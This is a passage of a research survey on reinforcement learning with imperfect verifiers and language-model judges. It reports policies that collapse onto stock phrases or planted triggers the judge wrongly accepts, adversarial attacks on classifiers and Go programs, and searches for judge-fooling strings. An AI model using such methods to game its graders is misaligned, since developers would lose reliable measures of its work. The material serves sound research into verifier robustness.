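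The policy stopped answering the questions. Its outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs consisted of a single stock phrase that normally introduces a solution, with no solution after it. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge rated about 90% of these outputs correct.

A test set of ordinary outputs would rarely contain such an answer, because an untrained policy normally goes on to attempt the problem. The judge's accuracy on real attempts therefore didn't show how it would grade one. Judges also differ greatly in how often they accept such outputs. When Zhao and colleagues submitted the same phrase as the answer to 6,000 questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%.

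A KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. Suppose one output in a billion originally consisted of the phrase alone. Raising that share to 94% takes about 19 nats of KL divergence, which makes the penalty about 0.19. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a policy whose acceptance rate rises from below about 70% to 90% gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. This estimate is rough because the run rescaled its rewards.

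Chance also affects whether a policy finds such an output. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which a pass/fail judge supplied the reward on competition maths problems. The ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. The collapse took hold within about 170 steps.

Zhao and colleagues reduced a judge's errors on unfamiliar outputs by adding labelled examples of similar outputs to its training data. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 160,000 labelled answers still accepted the stock phrase on 10.9% of questions in one collection. The researchers then trained the same base model on those answers plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, all labelled as incorrect answers. None of the added sentences matched the phrases used in the test, but the new judge accepted the stock phrase on only 2.0% of the questions.

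## Adversarial effects: what attacks on classifiers show about judges

The policy that collapsed onto a stock phrase did not need information about how its judge worked. It produced varied outputs, the judge wrongly gave a few of them high scores, and training made those more common. This was an example of the extremal effect, because the outputs were unlike ordinary answers. It was also an example of the adversarial effect, in which an optimizer concentrates on a verifier's errors because they raise the score.

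An optimizer can find a judge's errors by search or by reasoning about the judge. Search finds an error only after the policy happens to write an output that triggers it, because the score can't reinforce an output the policy hasn't written. A policy with a model of the judge can work out what the judge is likely to get wrong and exploit it on the first attempt. An error that the policy would never trigger by chance is therefore harmless under search, but a policy that models its judge might still exploit it.

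### Clean and adversarial accuracy

Image classifiers are the best-studied models under attack. A classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Let f(x) be the class it gives to picture x, and y the true class. Researchers report two figures:

clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y )

adversarial accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ )

Both probabilities are over natural pictures. Here δ is a change to the picture, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. A common choice of Δ lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

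Clean accuracy is an average and corresponds to a verifier's static accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is a worst-case measure, so a picture counts as a failure if even one allowed change fools the classifier. Because Δ includes making no change, adversarial accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for small changes to pictures that would maximize a network's error. They found hardly perceptible changes that made the network misclassify the pictures. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

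*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used such attacks to train better classifiers. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that minimize the average loss, a measure of error. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after the worst allowed change:

minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training picture, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It calculates how each colour value affects the loss, changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the picture back into the allowed range if necessary, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered picture with the original label.

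RobustBench, a public leaderboard, gives these figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2017 method) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best robust classifier listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Anyone who compared only clean accuracy would choose the standard classifier, which fails on every picture under attack. The best robust classifier was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first, but an attacker can make it fail on about a quarter of pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust classifier on RobustBench reaches 75.22% accuracy on clean pictures and 42.66% under attack.

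The adversarial figures are upper limits on accuracy, because an attack can miss errors. The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, combines several attacks, but other attacks sometimes find more errors. One defence scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a longer series of attacks. Some earlier defences left the errors in place and only made the gradients vanish, so PGD had no direction to follow. If an attack on a judge finds no errors, the attack may have been too weak.

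### Errors close to almost every input

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", explains how a classifier can be nearly perfect on average and still misclassify a point close to almost every input. In its 500-dimensional toy task, half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from.

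A small neural network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then took random points on the inner sphere and moved each along the surface in whatever direction raised the network's loss. They found misclassified points an average of 0.18 from the starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points were all on the sphere, so they were possible inputs.

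This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. The height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.045.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong. The errors are farthest from a typical point if they form a cap around one pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so the nearest error is only about 0.10 away. On a sphere in three dimensions, a 1% cap starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from it.

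In general, if the error rate on the sphere is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.21. Networks of three different designs all came close to the limit.

The argument doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. One network had a form suited to the task, and its boundary was set by 500 coefficients. Trained on 50 million points, it learned a perfect boundary. Trained on 1 million, it got most of the coefficients wrong but still made no mistakes on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the errors from coefficients that are too high cancel the errors from those that are too low, but an attacker can choose a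 point where they don't cancel.

The researchers also started this network from a perfect boundary and kept training it. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again. Ordinary training aims to reduce average loss, which can fall even as the network's worst-case performance declines. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that classifies the spheres robustly.

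The limit is much looser for real pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of pictures but was an average distance of 6.59 from a picture. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Digits vary mostly along a few directions, so for these pictures a low but nonzero error rate does not by itself force errors to be close.

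### Random noise and directed changes

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected nearby errors to something a developer can measure by sampling. They added random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a picture. Let μ be the share of these noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong is flat, the nearest error is at a distance of

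−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the noise has a total length of about 0.1 · √3072, or 5.5. The shortest change that causes an error is therefore about 24 times shorter than random noise that causes an error 1% of the time.

Only the part of a change that points towards the boundary moves the input closer to it. For random noise, that part has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest of the 5.5 is in other directions. An attacker puts the whole change in the direction of the boundary.

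Neural networks' boundaries are not flat, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the nearest errors were roughly where the formula predicts. An adversarially trained digit classifier was an exception, because it resisted small changes but did no better in noise. The noise test also exposed the defences that only made gradients vanish, which did no better in noise than an undefended network.

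The formula depends on distances between pictures, and text has no direct equivalent. But random tests still understate the danger for the same reason. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of randomly reworded wrong answers, a policy that learns which rewordings work can use those instead of the 99% that fail.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that robustness and clean accuracy conflict for certain kinds of data.

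For example, suppose a picture has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the true class 90% of the time. It also has 100 independent weak features, each averaging 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 toward the wrong class, the mean almost always changes sign, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is less accurate on clean data, but it is still right 90% of the time under attack, because the shift is too small to change that feature's sign.

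A judge may also rely on many weak cues that usually accompany correct answers, such as layout, tone and notation. A policy can easily change all of them.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real pictures are different because, in four image datasets, pictures of different classes are far enough apart that some classifier is both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that the existence of such a classifier doesn't mean a training method can find it. The proof uses a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple method learns to classify ordinary inputs perfectly in these tasks, but learning a robust classifier from the data can still be infeasible.

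In practice, there has usually been a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones. By its fitted formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the size of the change needed to fool a classifier to about a third.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with standard ones of the same or similar architecture. On average, the robust classifiers lost between 3.5 and 17.5 points of clean accuracy on each of four benchmarks. About half of the comparisons were between architectures that were similar but not identical, but the range for exact matches was still 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust classifiers beat their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The gap of 1.1 points in the CIFAR-10 table above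 is small partly because the robust classifier there is a much larger network with far more training data. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), extra unlabelled data improves the trade-off.

If judges faced the same trade-off, a developer who chose the judge with the highest static accuracy might get one that is easier to fool. In Wang's runs, however, the judges that were more accurate at the start tended to end up less deeply fooled. Those judges had not gone through adversarial training, so the comparison does not test how such training would affect their accuracy.

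### Superhuman Go programs

Classifiers may be easy to fool because they are not good enough. Programs that play the board game Go are a useful test of this explanation because they play far better than people. Go also removes the trade-off just described, since one player's gain is the other's loss and resisting an attack is therefore part of playing well.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They did not win by playing well, and the main one loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then captures the ring, which works because KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

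This adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The results depend on how many search steps the defended program takes before each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 steps.

- **Practice on ring positions.** KataGo's developer had added such positions to its training games, and the defended program no longer lost to the original adversary. A new adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against 512 search steps, and training it took 6% of the compute that had gone into the defended program. Another adversary used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo, even at 65,536 steps.
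- **Repeated attack and defence.** In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games against 512 steps, with less than 5% of the program's training compute, although it won only 4% against 4,096 steps. The adversary from the last round won 42% even against 65,536 steps.
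- **A different network.** KataGo's network has a convolutional design, which might have caused the weakness. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer instead. It reached top human level, but an adversary still beat it with a ring in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

Defending against any fixed attack was easy and worked well. A developer who tested the defended programs only on known attacks would have found almost no errors. But the programs failed against new adversaries, most of which used variations on the same ring. People handle these variations easily once they understand the idea, but the programs did not generalize from one to the next.

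### Differences that make judges safer

A policy usually has no access to its judge's gradients. An attacker can use one gradient calculation to learn how all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture affect the loss, while a policy gets at most one bit about a whole answer from a pass/fail verdict. Wang's runs, with 150 to 250 steps of 64 answers each, collected between 9,600 and 16,000 verdicts or scores. Searching this way is slow, so a short run may end before the policy has found many of the judge's errors.

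The Go adversaries had no gradients either and could only run KataGo's network on positions of their choice and see its output. The lack of gradients therefore makes errors harder to find but does not prevent attackers from finding them. The fresh adversary in the second defence needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor before it won more than 60% of games against an opponent using 256 search steps.

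A policy also has to write whole answers, while an attacker can set each pixel separately, so many of a judge's errors may involve strings that no policy would plausibly produce. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested a similar restriction on a controlled picture task. When they allowed only altered pictures that the task itself could have generated, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the remaining errors were on hard cases near the true boundary between classes.

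That is a large reduction, but it may not hold for other tasks. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres under the same kind of restriction. The restriction also weakens as a policy trains. The stock phrase, for example, was a very unusual answer before training and nearly the only one afterwards.

The most important difference is probably that a policy can earn the same reward by solving the problem, while an attacker on a classifier gains only from errors. If the policy already solves most problems, nearly all of the answers that training reinforces are correct. Under GRPO, when the verifier accepts every answer in a group, the rewards provide no training signal, because each one equals the group's mean.

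This protection depends on how hard it is to succeed without exploiting errors. The Go adversaries could in principle have won by learning to play better than KataGo, but exploiting a blind spot took far less training. Similarly, on questions that a policy can't solve, false positives are its only source of reward.

### Differences that make judges less safe

Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 is measured only on pictures that look almost identical to natural ones, and Ford and colleagues note that adversarially trained classifiers remain sensitive to slightly larger changes. A policy is not limited to small changes and can alter the length, format, language or entire content of its answer. A judge that is robust to small rewordings may therefore still accept a stock phrase as an answer.

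The small-change limit also lets defenders label altered inputs without checking each one. A slightly altered picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog, so adversarial training can generate as many correctly labelled examples as it needs. But when a policy writes a new answer, someone has to check whether it is correct, and the judge was supposed to replace that checking.

Attackers often compute a separate change for each picture, but the same change can work on many. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a single small change that makes a classifier fail on most natural pictures and carries over well to other networks. Errors of this kind raise a policy's reward more than errors specific to one question, because the policy answers all questions with the same weights. Once it learns an answer pattern that exploits the judge's error on many questions, every batch of training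 can reinforce that pattern.

Finally, a policy may come to model its judge. The Go adversaries had a model of their opponent, since they ran KataGo's own network before each move to predict its replies. The fresh adversary won 81% of games with this search and 13% without it, although dropping the search also removed ordinary planning ahead. A language model that shares its origins with its judge could predict the judge's verdict by considering how it would grade the answer itself. It would then need gradients less and would not have to find errors by chance.

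With no limit on the allowed changes, adversarial accuracy is not a useful measure for judges. A judge would fail on every question for which any wrong answer could fool it, and that may be nearly all of them. Tseng and colleagues had the same difficulty in Go, where no natural limit exists. One of their measures of robustness is the compute needed to train an adversary that beats the program. Wang similarly measured how far a policy moves before its judge's FPR rises substantially. Unlike clean accuracy, this measures how much optimization a judge withstands.

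## Which verifier errors a policy can learn to exploit

A policy in training can learn about its verifier's errors only from its own answers and their rewards. Suppose it writes eight answers to one question. Two are correct, two are wrong but begin with "Certainly", and the other four are wrong and begin differently. The verifier accepts the two correct answers and the two wrong ones that begin with "Certainly". Under GRPO, each accepted answer gets an advantage (its reward relative to the group) of +1, and each rejected answer gets −1.

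The sum of the advantages of all answers that share a feature shows roughly how strongly the group reinforces that feature. A numbered list that appears in two accepted and two rejected answers gets 0. Correct arithmetic and the opening word "Certainly" both get +2, so the group reinforces them about equally, but the opening word is much easier to learn.

A single group can reinforce a feature by accident, but these accidents cancel out over many groups. The policy learns to exploit an error only if the verifier consistently rewards the same feature.

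### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if they also depend on other properties of the question or the answer.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 80 of the 400 wrong answers in a test set, a false positive rate of 20%. The first accepts each wrong answer with 20% probability. The second accepts exactly the wrong answers that contain a code block. Rewriting a wrong answer doesn't improve its chances with the first verifier, so a policy can get more reward only by being correct more often. With the second, a policy that puts a code block in every answer raises the false positive rate to 100%.

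Real verifiers often repeat the same errors. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out over training, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out. But a policy can learn to exploit a recurring error only if it writes answers that trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Why the sign of TPR − FPR matters

For random errors, a short calculation predicts the direction of training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the expected reward of a single answer. A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

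expected reward = FPR + J · c, where J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (FPR), Youden's index. If a share p of a group's answers is correct, the group's mean reward averages FPR + J · p. Subtracting this mean leaves an expected J · (1 − p) for a correct answer and −J · p for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. The separate FPR term cancels because it raises every answer's expected reward equally.

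After GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, σ, the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers in a large group differ by J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to derive how p changes in a simplified policy that gives either a right or a wrong answer:

rate of change of p = η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

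Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p moves. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, p has no tendency to change, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. With a smaller positive J, p still rises towards 1 but more slowly. By the paper's estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

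Two conditions limit that promise. A policy that never solves a problem stays at p = 0 regardless of the verifier. If the developer adds a KL penalty, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the original policy, so a smaller J means lower final accuracy even with unlimited training.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python tasks and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks on the first attempt.

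| J | FPR | Correct answers rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction matches the theory in every row. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

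The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the formula gives a reason. At an accuracy of 13%, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers and every correct one has σ = 0.44, so J/σ is 0.68. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers and every wrong one accepts so few answers that σ is only 0.19, so J/σ is 1.55. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the gap narrows to about 0.60 versus 0.75. Under the formula, the order reverses when most answers are correct, so false positives should do more harm on hard tasks and false negatives on easy ones.

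### How much random noise training tolerates

The best-known result comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the training questions, reducing J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after training without noise. With rewards inverted on half the questions, J is zero and the model learned nothing.

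Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on short Python tasks. With some probability, they inverted all the test results for a group of answers. Qwen3 8B's average score late in training was within 1 point of the clean run's at inversion rates up to 20% and about 2 points below it at 30%, but it fell substantially at rates of 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They do not claim a general threshold.

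Inverting every verdict in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε) times the clean one, so it still has the correct sign at any rate below 50%. At a rate of 10%, flipping individual answers or individual tests lowered performance at the best checkpoint by 3 to 5 points, compared with about 1 point or less for whole groups, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. This may be partly because, when all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping one verdict gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, while flipping all eight leaves every reward equal and provides no training signal.

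Random noise also harms training less than it harms selection. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, flipping 10% of verdicts reduced the gain from best-of-32 selection by 43%. When *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* used the same noisy verifier as a training reward, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from clean training. Selection depends on a single set of noisy verdicts for each question, while training averages over thousands.

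J does not predict every result. Gupta and Joshi list several exceptions:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted 30% of its questions, although J was 0.4.
- In another study, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study had a KL penalty and a fixed training length, and it left out a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.
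- Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from purely random rewards, for which J is zero. Correct rewards gained 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before.

The tolerance may not carry over to real judges. When Plesner and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter language model predict the test results, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 for clean training. The two judges differed in both the rate and the kind of their errors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed to the gap.

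### Planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues made that separation by adding errors of known kinds to a perfect verifier. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model generated four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 further questions.

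| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
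| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers distinguish three outcomes besides normal training. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends near it. In a plateau, accuracy rises, then stalls well below the clean run. In a collapse, it falls. Random errors mostly caused delays, though OLMo ended 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. Repeats with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

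The plateau under the 10% tolerance occurred because the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. Accuracy did not fall, since nearly correct answers still require most of the right arithmetic.

"Certainly" and "python" led to different results because learning to write "python" also changed how the policy answered. The policy usually worked through the sum as before after opening with "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote something like a program and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. At the start of training, an ordinary attempt was right about one time in five, for an average reward of 0.2, while any answer containing "python" earned 1.

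Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English and so initially rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. A policy can avoid the property that causes a false negative, but its answers still have to be correct to earn the reward.

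A false positive also has to be reliable for a policy to exploit it. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to the clean run. When the rule applied 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This is probably because always using the trigger with otherwise wrong answers would earn at most about 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, while solving the problems could earn 0.86. The policy could still exploit the error early on, before its arithmetic was good enough to earn more.

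### Trigger frequency and conditional advantage

To find out which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, using a different three-word phrase each time. The verifier accepted any answer that contained that run's phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. They compared the results with each phrase's initial frequency and conditional advantage.

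Conditional advantage measures whether answers containing the phrase tend to be better or worse than others. The researchers calculated each answer's advantage using the correct verdicts, then averaged over the answers that contained the phrase. If all questions are equally hard, this equals

(accuracy with the phrase − overall accuracy) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the correct verdicts. With an overall accuracy of 20%, σ is 0.4. If answers with a certain phrase are right 28% of the time, its conditional advantage is 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2. If they are right 15% of the time, it is about −0.13.

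Four of the phrases show how the two properties combine:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of normal solutions, so the policy could use them more often and still solve many problems, and its accuracy plateaued. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt. The policy learned to keep repeating the prompt without answering, and its accuracy collapsed. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the policy stopped writing it.

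Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, and final accuracy for these four phrases does not rise or fall steadily with the product. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" (2% final accuracy), −0.008 for "let me verify" (89%), 0.011 for "add the first" (72%) and 0.033 for "to the result" (68%). Gupta and Joshi also say a low conditional advantage is why the policy failed to exploit the "python" trigger when its rule applied half the time. But conditional advantage depends only on the correct verdicts, so it is the same however often the rule applies.

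The explanation for "let me verify" is also incomplete. Egashira and colleagues say that correct verdicts would not reinforce a rare phrase associated with wrong answers, but the planted verifier gave full reward to every answer containing the phrase. Repeating the prompt may be easier to learn than working "let me verify" into every answer, and neither factor measures that difference.

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit for that kind of reason. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, its false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the error only delayed training. The policy exploited the error most when the range was around 300 tokens, close to the length its answers reached in clean training. In another study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps,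 and never exploited the other two. Biases less connected with the task took longer to exploit.

Whether an error does harm also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that had reduced the other models' performance to almost zero had no effect on it.

### When the verifier with the lower error rate does worse

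The conditional advantages allow a rough estimate of each verifier's initial false positive rate. Assuming OLMo's starting accuracy was 20%, the "to the result" verifier accepted about 10% of wrong answers before training, and the "reason step by" verifier accepted about 14%. Despite these similar rates, OLMo's final accuracy was 68% with the first verifier and 2% with the second. In a longer run, OLMo reached 87.4% with a verifier that accepted a random 50% of wrong answers. By the same estimate, "add the first" began with a false positive rate of about 5% and "let me verify" with about 6%, but "add the first" gave the worse result.

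In a more direct test, Egashira and colleagues halved the verifier's tolerance range for inaccurate answers, so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value. The original verifier would also have accepted all of these wrong answers, so the new one had a lower initial FPR. It still led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on one side push the policy towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

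J measured before training fails for the same reason. At first, the "python" verifier accepted every correct answer and few wrong ones, so its J was close to 1. Once every answer contained the trigger, the verifier accepted them all and J was zero. Rad and colleagues allow the rates in their formula to change over time, but the formula can't predict how a systematic error will change them.

### Searching a verifier before training

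Average error rates can miss a dangerous trigger, so a developer can search for triggers directly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately odd inputs. Ray ran each case through two verifiers, one with known bugs and one with stricter rules, and looked for wrong answers that only the first accepted.

The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none of them. The buggy maths verifier took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer. Of the repairs tested one at a time, requiring a marked final answer helped this verifier most, cutting its false positive rate from 83% to 23%.

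An optimizer that saw only the rewards found such an error within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on maths and 98 of 100 on tool calls. But it chose from a fixed set of answer templates that included the bugs' triggers, and Ray did not train a language model. The experiment shows that an optimizer that tries such answers can easily find the errors, but it does not show how often a real policy would try them.

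Gupta and Joshi searched for triggers that language models are more likely to write. They looked through a judge's own outputs for short strings that would make it accept wrong answers. The strings they found raised the false positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When they appended more realistic strings to answers, the rate was 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

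A developer who finds a trigger can then sample the policy to see how often it occurs. Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 answers. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. But it would appear about 13 times in the 128,000 answers that a 500-step run generates, even if training never made it more common. It is unknown whether 13 occurrences are enough for the policy to learn the trigger, because all the phrases in their experiment started at a frequency of 5% or more.

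## Error rates of the same judge before and after optimization

Egashira and colleagues measured the effects of errors they had planted, but a real judge has errors that nobody has listed. The direct way to measure how optimization affects those errors is to freeze the judge's weights, train a policy on its verdicts, and compare the judge's FPR on the policy's wrong answers before and after training. Few people have done this. Gupta and Joshi, whose October 2026 survey covers studies up to September, warn that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, but add that this "has not been measured directly in RL". Wang, in a paper from the same month, measured the change in FPR for twelve pairings of policy and judge.

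### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 5,473 GSM8K questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, received the question and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and output a verdict without reasoning first. The starting rates come from a fairly large static test of 256 questions with eight answers each per policy. The late rates are averages over training steps 101 to 150 using the same threshold.

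| Judge | Policy | AUC at start | FPR at start | FPR late in training | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% |
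| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
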